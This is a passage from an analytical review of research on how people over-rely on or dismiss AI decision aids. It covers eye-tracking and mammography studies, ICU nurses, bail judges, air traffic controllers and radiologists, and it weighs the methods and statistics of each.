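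People can also search less widely when the AI gives no alert. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that in these cases the readers' eyes settled on fewer points and for less time. Because the same readers examined the images both ways, this is fairly direct evidence that AI output can cut a search short. However, the study is small, includes far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, and concerns missing alerts, not wrong diagnoses.

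Acting on the advice can also prevent people from getting the evidence they need to check it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians could have discovered this, since they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. But they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, which left each physician an average of only about three untreated patients out of 30 for comparison.

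Asked afterwards how effective the drug was, from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. Their estimate was too high for the "highly sensitive" patients, from whom they had rarely withheld the drug, but almost exactly right for the others, from whom they had often withheld it. The 69.5 is very close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, as if they had judged the drug only by its successes. The plant operator has the same problem. If they isolate the exchanger every time the AI reports a leak, and nobody inspects it afterwards, they will never learn how often there was no leak.

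A second experiment shows that missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. The drug in this experiment was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians withheld it from about 19 of the 30 patients labeled "less sensitive" and saw most of them recover anyway. They still rated its effectiveness at 47 for that group and 68 for the other, when the correct rating was zero for both. People often come to believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the AI's labels can't explain all of the overestimation. The labels account for the gap between the two ratings. But because they also determined whom the physicians treated, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from a biased sample of patients and how much from a biased interpretation of that sample.

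### Looking without seeing

The other 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the capsule had opened every reading they needed. The readings contradicted the aid, and the students had trained for hours to interpret them. Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the same pace as when the aid had been right.

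The slower pace is partly a result of noticing the contradiction, because people who spot one stop to look at it. The timing therefore shows that the other students did not react to the contradiction, but not why. To find out why, a second experiment with 88 students stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen.

Eleven of the 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped necessary checks, and five had made them all. Of those five, four could not correctly report what they had just looked at. The fifth described the contradictory readings accurately, but he had followed the aid anyway and could not clearly say why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

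Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, where people miss something they are looking straight at because their attention is elsewhere. But three of the four students who misreported the readings made the same mistake. They said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may have paid too little attention to register the number and filled it in later from the diagnosis, or they may have misread it because they expected a normal one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers asked only after the students had decided, and because there were so few students. It supports the claim that contradictory evidence can fail to register even when people look at it. It is also plausible that people bend the evidence to fit the advice, but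 these results are only consistent with that and don't establish it.

Across the two experiments, 29 students followed wrong advice, and 16 of them had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. Most students who opened the readings judged them sensibly, as Skitka's scenarios had suggested people might. But a rule requiring operators to open the relevant readings would not have helped the 16 who had already opened them.

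### When the verdict outweighs the data

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and test results, so participants did not have to search for anything. Depending on the experimental condition, it also showed a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

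Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. With the most misleading predictions, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, including in some cases they had handled easily without AI.

Once the prediction was on the screen, the notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that did not support the prediction. On their own, the notes had influenced participants' ratings, though less than the prediction did, so participants had not simply ignored them. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away".

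This is good evidence that a prediction can influence people more than the data displayed beside it, but it doesn't show why. The bar was prominent, but it also offered a conclusion, whereas the notes left participants to draw their own. Separating these two effects would require showing the same prediction in small grey type. Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants followed wrong predictions because they could not reliably tell which ones were wrong, not because they were saving effort or knowingly leaving the decision to the AI. Nearly all the participants were students, so experienced intensive-care nurses might do better.

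Experience did help in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the same scans had a false AI mark. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. In the mammography study, by contrast, very experienced radiologists were right less often when the suggestion was wrong. One possible reason is that a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, which a suggested BI-RADS category does not. Someone who knows the anatomy can then see that there is no aneurysm at the marked spot.

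People may also read the evidence correctly and still act on the AI's wrong reading. Atman and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The estimate was right in half of the 300 evaluations and deliberately wrong in the other half. The residents classified each case and then recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine yearly scan. They classified the case correctly in 93 of the 150 evaluations with a wrong estimate. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they still recommended management that matched the AI's mistake. For example, a resident might have recognised a suspicious lump but put off the biopsy because the AI estimated a low risk.

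Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees keep their independence when they classify a case but give it up when they decide how to manage it. They report that a wrong classification was paired with the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations, but this figure is inconsistent with their totals. If 18 of the 93 correctly classified cases had the wrong management, at most 75 cases had both right. The residents chose the right management in 101 cases, so at least 26 of these, or 17% of all 150, must have had the wrong classification.

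Among residents in their first three years, correct classifications also fell, from 57.3% when the AI's estimate was right to 38.7% when it was wrong, and correct management fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. More advanced residents' results barely changed on either measure. No one recorded a plan before seeing the estimate, so some of the 18 might have chosen the same management without it. Still, many residents seem to have sensed a problem, since their median confidence in the estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was right and 2 out of 5 when it was wrong.

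### Whether the effect is special to automation

Physicians who know about AI's weaknesses can still accept its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary reference sources as they wished. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

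Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the raw gap in the affected cases was about 23 points. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. All the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show whether it helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning signal on 72 physicians with AI training.

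Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the result shows only what wrong information does to physicians, whatever its source. The trial is open to this objection because both groups got advice from ChatGPT, and the only difference was whether it contained errors. A textbook with the same errors might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the gap in scores may exist because good advice helped the control group.

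Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This seems to support the objection that the harm to accuracy comes from the wrong information rather than from automation. If so, a wrong second opinion from a colleague could mislead an operator much as a wrong AI does, which matters for any workplace that sends disagreements to another person.

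Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias in terms of the search for evidence, so accuracy alone is not a full test of it. Two groups could make equally many mistakes, one by accepting an AI's advice without checking other sources and the other by checking them and still deferring to an expert. A better test would give people right and wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert, and use Manzey and colleagues' method of logging which other sources they opened. If people opened fewer sources when they thought the advice came from an AI, automation would have an effect of its own. Manzey's comparison group had no adviser, and the physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues saw only AI labels, so neither study can show whether it does.

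Changing the label also leaves out how people usually come to trust a machine. The plant's AI gives advice on every alarm, and the operator may see it be right for months before it makes a serious mistake. They might ask a colleague about one alarm in fifty. Onnasch and Wickens (2013) write in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* that operators sometimes over-rely on automation because it worked properly for a long time before its first failure. A colleague with the same record might earn the same trust. But few colleagues are available for every decision, so people's ordinary readiness to take advice could do more damage when the adviser is a machine.

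### Planted errors and artificial error rates

In many of these studies the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, for example, gave six radiologists sham AI results for 90 chest X-rays and made 12 of them wrong. The rates vary widely:

| Study | Wrong advice | Share |
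|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 1 of 19 diagnoses | 5% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 12 of 90 X-rays | 13% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, main set | 12 of 40 mammograms | 30% |
| Qazi and colleagues, group with errors | 3 of 6 cases | 50% |
| Atman and colleagues | 150 of 300 evaluations | 50% |

Such rates exaggerate the total harm because they cover only the cases where the AI is wrong. If an operator lets through 80% of the AI's errors, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time leads to 240 bad decisions in 1,000, while one that is wrong 2% of the time leads to 16.

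A study with many noticeable errors may instead understate how readily people accept a rare one, because people who keep seeing bad advice have good reason to become suspicious. In a workplace with a better AI, they would have less reason. In Manzey's second experiment, half the students saw the aid fail once at the beginning. Afterwards they made 97.4% of the necessary checks, against 92.0% for the others, and 2 of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, against 9 of 44. How long the aid had worked before it failed made no clear difference, as 6 of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 5 of 44 after twenty. But the students used the aid for only a few hours, and trust in a real system can build up over years.

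Planted errors also tend to fall on easier cases than an AI's own errors. A researcher who wants to measure over-reliance will usually choose cases that people can get right alone, as 13 of the 14 unaided students did in the capsule. An AI's own errors often fall on hard cases, where the advice does less additional harm because the operator might have gone wrong anyway, but the algorithm that Morey and colleagues tested also struggled with some cases that nurses found easy. Planted errors can also be unusually large. The wrong risk estimates in the study by Atman and colleagues were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and an error of 10 points would have been harder to spot.

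These experiments therefore provide better evidence of how wrong advice is accepted than of how often. The comparison with unaided students in the capsule and the finding that some people open the right reading but miss what it shows both hold whatever the error rate in a real plant. The 20% accuracy of inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions does not apply to a screening clinic. Estimating accuracy there would require the errors that the clinic's own AI makes, at their actual rate, and readers whose decisions affect patients.

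## Why correct advice is dismissed

In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial in Sweden, the AI examined real patients' mammograms and made its own errors at their natural rate. From April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and the AI each examined the mammograms of 54,991 women. When any of the three flagged a mammogram, a consensus meeting decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Dembrower and colleagues (2025) compared the outcomes of these flags. The two middle columns of the table show their results as reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is calculated from those two.

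| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist alone | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The meeting recalled women three times as often when one radiologist alone had flagged the mammogram as when the AI alone had. Yet among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. In both groups, one of the three readers had flagged the mammogram, so a meeting that counted votes would have treated them alike.

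This suggests under-reliance on the AI but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer. Of every 1,000 women flagged by the AI alone, the meeting recalled 46, of whom 10 had cancer. If none of the other 954 had cancer, the meeting dismissed only false alarms. If 3% of them did, it missed about 29 cancers. The table is consistent with both possibilities. In the second, the women the meeting dismissed would have been slightly more likely to have cancer than the women it recalled after both radiologists, but not the AI, had flagged them.

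Dembrower and colleagues plan to count interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. A high count among women whose AI flags were dismissed would show that radiologists relied too little on the AI, but not that they distrusted it. Dembrower and colleagues point out that the signs only the AI picks up may be less obvious to a radiologist.

An operator might dismiss a correct leak warning for any of the reasons below. Each would leave a different pattern in the operator's decisions.

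| Reason for dismissing the warning | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The operator knows their own reasons better than the AI's | They also give a colleague's opinion too little weight, but take advice readily when they have no view of their own |
| Earlier warnings were false | They dismiss warnings but still rely on the AI when it reports no problem |
| They once saw the AI make an obvious mistake | They lose more trust than they would after the same mistake by a colleague |
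| The AI proposes a different way of handling the problem | They reject advice more often the further it departs from their own method |
| They dislike taking advice at all | They reject it whoever gives it, even when it matches their own method |
| They know something the AI doesn't | When they override the AI, they are usually right |

### Giving one's own view extra weight

Operators may dismiss correct advice because they know their own reasons better than the AI's. An operator who suspects a sensor can recall in detail how it drifted last winter, but sees only the AI's conclusion and perhaps a line of explanation. People often discount other people's advice for much the same reason. *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 clinicians at two English hospitals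 that had tried out AI for reading heart scans. The clinicians considered their own diagnoses better than the AI's and kept them when the two disagreed. They may have been right, since interviews can't show who was more accurate.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight radiologists give to AI. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. They treated the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the correct answers.

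To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the estimates of the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without AI:

log-odds of final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of own estimate.

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Someone who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1, but the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

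Suppose the plant operator puts the chance of a leak at 20%, and the AI's advice is 16 times as likely if there is a leak as if there isn't. If the AI's evidence is independent of the operator's, the operator's estimate should rise to 80%. With the radiologists' weights, it would rise only to 38%, and the operator would still order a new sensor.

The size of the discount depends on whether the radiologists allowed for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The figure of 0.26 comes from the best-fitting version of the formula, in which they treat the two as independent although both come from the same X-ray. In a version that allows for the overlap, b is 0.53 and d is 1.02. The radiologists underweighted the AI in both versions.

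Underweighting alone can't explain why the radiologists gained nothing from the AI. A person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction and should benefit somewhat. The radiologists did benefit when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but they did worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the worse results to counting shared evidence twice. Persuading the radiologists to give the AI more weight could therefore make some of their errors larger, unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

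The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and figures on its accuracy, and in a closing survey only 16% thought it inaccurate, so their low b does not mean that they distrusted it. Agarwal and colleagues do not settle whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or misjudged how informative the AI was.

The formula also may not hold for other tasks. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. An AI then told them "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and they could revise their estimates. People moved furthest when the AI contradicted a view they held with near certainty. The formula predicts the opposite. With the radiologists' weights and the advice in the plant example, someone who started at 50% would move 17 points, and someone who started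 at 5% only about 8.

One rule that fits this pattern is that people move part of the way towards the nearest belief consistent with the advice. Someone who puts the chance of "over 21" at 5% and hears "more likely over 21" might move to 25%. They would be much less sure than before, but a yes-or-no measure would record that they ignored the advice. Half the participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, so their caution may have been reasonable.

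### False alarms and visible errors

Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. In the earlier example of a plant where leaks are rare, an operator who dismisses every disputed leak warning is right 98% of the time but misses every leak that only the AI detected.

If false alarms lead people to dismiss correct advice, we would expect them to dismiss the AI's warnings but still trust its all-clears. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. But this difference could arise even if false alarms had not made radiologists distrust the AI, because when a condition is rare, positive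 findings are more likely to be wrong than negative ones.

Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. If false alarms had taught them to ignore the AI, rejections should have risen. They may have learned that the findings were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which. Some radiologists rejected half the positive findings and others almost none, so unless their patients differed greatly, at least some of them were rejecting too many or too few.

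Radiologists also diagnosed clots where the AI had found none. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot, so the AI was probably right about some of the original scans. However, treatment can dissolve a clot in that time, and patients who have a second scan may not be typical.

Dismissing warnings can also make an AI's record look worse than it is. In ScreenTrustCAD, more than 95% of the flags raised only by the AI led to no recall, so the radiologists could not immediately learn whether any of those women had cancer. If they assumed that every dismissed flag was a false alarm, they would seem to have more reason to dismiss the next one. The same could happen to the clinicians in Kenya who ignored some of their red alerts.

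False alarms reduce trust gradually, but algorithm aversion can set in after a single conspicuous error. Westin, Borst and Hilburn review earlier research in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* and write that people tend to trust automation more than a human adviser at first but forgive its errors less. One suggested reason is that people judge a human adviser by lasting traits and a machine by its performance. A plant operator might blame a colleague's misreading on a bad night's sleep but take the same mistake by the AI as a sign that the system is faulty.

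A tired colleague who misreads a curve may read it correctly the next day, but an AI that misreads it will probably do so again, at least until someone changes the software. It is therefore reasonable for an operator to lose trust in the AI on similar curves. Extending that distrust to cases that have little in common with the one the AI got wrong is a mistake.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the source of advice itself matters. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

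Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The label affected their ratings about half as much as the correctness of the advice did, but it had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses. The other physicians in the study showed no clear effect of the label on either measure. People's ratings of AI advice can therefore be a poor guide to whether they follow it.

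The experiment doesn't test how people react to a visible error. That would require showing them the same mistake under both labels and then measuring whether they followed the next piece of advice. But the experiment is relevant to ScreenTrustCAD. If radiologists follow identical advice equally often under either label, the low recall rate for the AI's flags may have more to do with which mammograms it flagged than with the fact that a machine flagged them. Eight X-rays in an online study are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as radiologists in a consensus meeting may have to overrule colleagues who saw nothing.

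### Advice that solves the problem differently

An operator may agree with the AI about what is wrong and still reject its solution. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, a controller can choose which one to turn, in which direction and when, and several of these solutions may be safe. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), part of the MUFASA project, tested how 16 professional controllers responded to advice that did or did not match their own approach. The controllers accepted matching advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

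The matching advice was a set of disguised replays of each controller's own earlier solutions, which the controllers believed came from a machine. According to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, which describes the follow-up project, they rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 24%. These rejections are hard to attribute to an unfamiliar method, because the method was the controllers' own. They might have been biased against machines, resistant to advice from anyone, unable to see the reasoning behind the solution, or inconsistent in how they solved the same problem on different days.

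Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers' inconsistency could explain why they rejected replays of their own solutions. In MUFASA 2, 14 Swedish controllers and trainees each solved the same conflict four times, with other scenarios in between so they wouldn't recognize it. Seven always steered the aircraft they had chosen behind the other one and four always steered it in front, but three did each twice. Only six always chose the same aircraft. A replay of an earlier solution may therefore differ from what the controller would do now. Westin and colleagues add that the replays may have captured the wrong features of a controller's style. A more direct test of the inconsistency explanation would be to check whether the least consistent controllers reject the most replays.

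The follow-up also tried to test for bias against machines by telling five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and the rest from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, and some reported accepting advice they disagreed with. With almost no rejections to compare, the project couldn't show whether controllers resist machines in particular or advice in general. The controllers did rate the supposedly human solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical, much as the radiologists rated supposedly human advice more highly.

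A later project, MAHALO, examined more closely what controllers mean by a good match. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Some of the advice followed the controller's own past decisions, some followed the group's average, and some came from a model designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

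The type of advice controllers preferred varied between scenarios. They preferred the optimized advice to the personal advice in one Italian scenario, and the reverse in one Swedish scenario. One likely reason is that the optimized advice left about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft in Italy and over 10 in Sweden. Controllers whose preferred distance was close to the advised one tended to respond more favorably. In one scenario with a full explanation, the typical controller in this group left the advised distance unchanged, while the typical controller whose preferred distance was further from it changed it by 2.6 miles.

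The evidence for this is only suggestive. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers into groups after seeing how their preferences were distributed, then compared the groups on seven measures in four scenarios, each with three levels of explanation. Of the 84 comparisons, 11 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about four, and one of the 11 was in the opposite direction.

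Explaining the advice more fully did not raise acceptance overall and sometimes seemed to lower it. The explanation included the distance the AI was aiming for, which made it easier for controllers to notice that they wanted a different one. Lower acceptance is not a failure if people are rejecting advice that they now understand better. Rejecting sound advice may also do little harm in this task, since the controller's own solution may be just as safe.

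Matching advice to an operator's habits can get it accepted, but an AI that always proposed what the operator would have done could never correct the operator's mistakes. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws guidelines from MAHALO, advises against systems that merely imitate the controller. It recommends that the AI adapt to personal preferences when several solutions are about equally good, and explain why when it departs from those preferences for a better solution.

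### When the operator knows something the AI does not

Operators are right to dismiss advice when they have information the AI lacks and it is strong enough to outweigh the AI's record. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely. The AI in their experiment was given only the image. Giving radiologists the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers. An ideal combination of the radiologists' judgments and the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than the AI alone, so the radiologists' judgments did contain useful information.

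But having the history did not make them measurably better at using the AI's predictions. To override the AI well, people must also recognize which of the facts they know are relevant to the decision.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States override an algorithm's recommendations. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they should consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. The algorithm scores that risk from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges, and recommends release or detention. The judges also see information that the algorithm doesn't use, such as where the defendant lives and any warning signs court staff noted. They overrode about 12% of recommendations to release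 and more than half of recommendations to detain.

Evaluating these overrides runs into the same problem as the screening trial. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody observes how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. More lenient judges release many of the defendants whom stricter judges would detain, which helps to show how such defendants behave. The researchers used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Holding the share constant prevents a judge from looking worse just for being more lenient.

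On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't have told them apart by override rates alone. They appear to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they were more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money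 problems, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

These explanations are less certain than the gap in performance, because nobody assigned judges to use particular kinds of information. The results also come from one city and a fairly simple scoring system. Even the better judges would have less to add to an AI that already accounted for mental health and drug use.

Some overrides reflect the judge's incentives and have little to do with information about the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. An approaching election gives a judge no information about whether a defendant will appear in court, but it makes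 releasing someone against the algorithm's advice riskier for the judge.

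## What operators do once they notice the conflict

Suppose the plant operator has blamed the sensor, then sees that the AI has diagnosed an exchanger leak and realizes that both can't be right. They may wonder whether they or the AI misread the curve, and may look for something that would explain the difference before deciding. Most experiments record only people's first and final answers. To follow the steps in between, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while they diagnosed patients with AI advice.

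In the main experiment, 47 medical students and first-year physicians decided whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. They saw a lung scan, a table of values calculated from it, and the AI's recommendation, either "COPD" or "no COPD". The researchers told them that the AI was 90% accurate, but gave each participant one right and one wrong recommendation. The scan and the table always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so participants could check the advice against them.

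The novices were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with right advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who saw the wrong recommendation, 36 first reached the correct diagnosis but only 24 finished with it, so at least 12 gave up a correct diagnosis.

### Doubt about oneself and about the AI

Jussupow and colleagues use the term self-monitoring for people's assessment of their own thinking, and system-monitoring for their assessment of the AI's. Either can concern general ability or the reasoning in a particular case. An operator who thinks "I'm new to heat exchangers" or "this AI is usually right" is judging ability. Thoughts like "I never looked at the flow rate" or "the AI may be reacting to that spike" concern the reasoning about this alarm, and they give the operator something specific to check.

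One novice correctly recognized COPD but accepted the AI's wrong advice without going back to the scan. She only compared her ability with the AI's, reflecting that she was no expert on the disease and saying that in a clinic she would ask one. Afterwards she recalled wondering "who's right now, me or the tool?" Novices who made this comparison mostly sided with the AI. Ignoring the AI without further thought was much more common among the experienced radiologists and among 21 other novices who saw the advice only after making a diagnosis.

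Comparing abilities has some merit. If the AI had been 90% accurate, as the novices believed, and its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have been right in about 73% of disagreements. But the evidence that could settle the disagreement was already on the screen, and rechecking it would have taken little time.

### Investigation and justification

Other physicians did go back to the data, but many focused on only one of the two diagnoses. Some reread the findings behind their first diagnosis and gave the AI's answer little thought. Others looked for ways the AI could be right. One had noted several signs of COPD, but after seeing the AI's answer of "no COPD" he settled on emphysema, a form of lung damage that can be part of COPD. This let him report an unhealthy lung without contradicting the AI.

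A few physicians looked for reasons why the AI might be wrong, which Jussupow and colleagues call "explaining away". One blamed a single value in the table and another a badly rendered image, though there was nothing wrong with either. These physicians were correct to reject the advice only because it happened to be wrong, and the same approach would have led them to dismiss correct advice.

Some physicians weighed both answers. One went over the scan again from top to bottom, compared it with the previous patient's, considered what might support "no COPD", and kept her correct diagnosis.

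A search is investigation rather than justification if a possible result could change the decision. If the plant operator opens the maintenance log and reads about last winter's sensor drift, that should not change the odds that the tube has cracked today, because the entry would be there either way. The mechanical gauge, by contrast, should show a different reading if the tube has cracked.

An operator's reasons for thinking the AI is wrong can be judged the same way. "The AI doesn't really know this plant" is equally true on days when the AI is right, so it doesn't help the operator judge today's advice. "The contractor may have left the sensor badly connected this morning" would be a good reason to doubt the AI, and the operator can check by sending someone to look. Such an explanation is a useful start to an investigation if the operator then tests it.

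People can't easily tell from their own confidence whether they have investigated. Physicians who explained the advice away rated their confidence in their decisions at 3.34 on average, almost the same as the 3.30 of those who weighed both answers, and they were more satisfied. Those who deferred to the AI without rechecking the data averaged 1.81. The groups were small, and the researchers defined them after reading the transcripts, so the exact figures matter less than the similarity between the first two groups.

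When the advice was wrong, the experienced radiologists rechecked the data more than the novices did, but they also more often settled on a diagnosis that fitted both their own view and the AI's. They were not detectably more accurate than the novices, although with only 12 experienced radiologists, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

One-sided searching also happens without an AI. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, reanalyzed recordings of five crews of licensed nuclear operators in a simulator. They looked for signs of confirmation bias, such as sticking to an early theory, explaining away conflicting evidence, and looking only where the theory predicted a problem. In one scenario, a large rupture in one steam generator masked a smaller leak in another, so crews had to keep searching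 even after finding a good explanation for the alarms. Andersen and colleagues found evidence of confirmation bias, but five crews are too few to show how common it is.

### What radiologists do when they question the AI

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month observational study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, with more than 1,000 documented cases. In each department, radiologists formed a judgment before looking at the AI's result, which came without an explanation and usually differed from theirs. Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results.

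| Diagnosis | What the AI showed | What radiologists did when they disagreed | Effect on their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles on a CT scan | Zoomed in, scrolled through neighboring slices, changed the contrast, compared earlier scans | Often revised it, or overruled the AI with more confidence |
| Breast cancer | Shapes on a mammogram | Glanced at the marked area and usually dismissed it | Rarely changed it |
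| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | Looked again at the same X-ray and the same textbook images | Rarely changed it |

One lung radiologist, puzzled by three AI marks on areas he had not flagged, examined each one, accepted two and rejected the third. Another looked at two marks and recognized normal bone that can resemble a lung nodule. In both cases the AI had pointed to a specific place, which the radiologist could then view in several new ways on the CT scan.

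A radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the AI put it close to 10. She said she would try to find out why, but like the plant operator who rereads the pressure curve, she had no new evidence to consult. She looked again at the X-ray and the textbook she had just used, and kept her answer.

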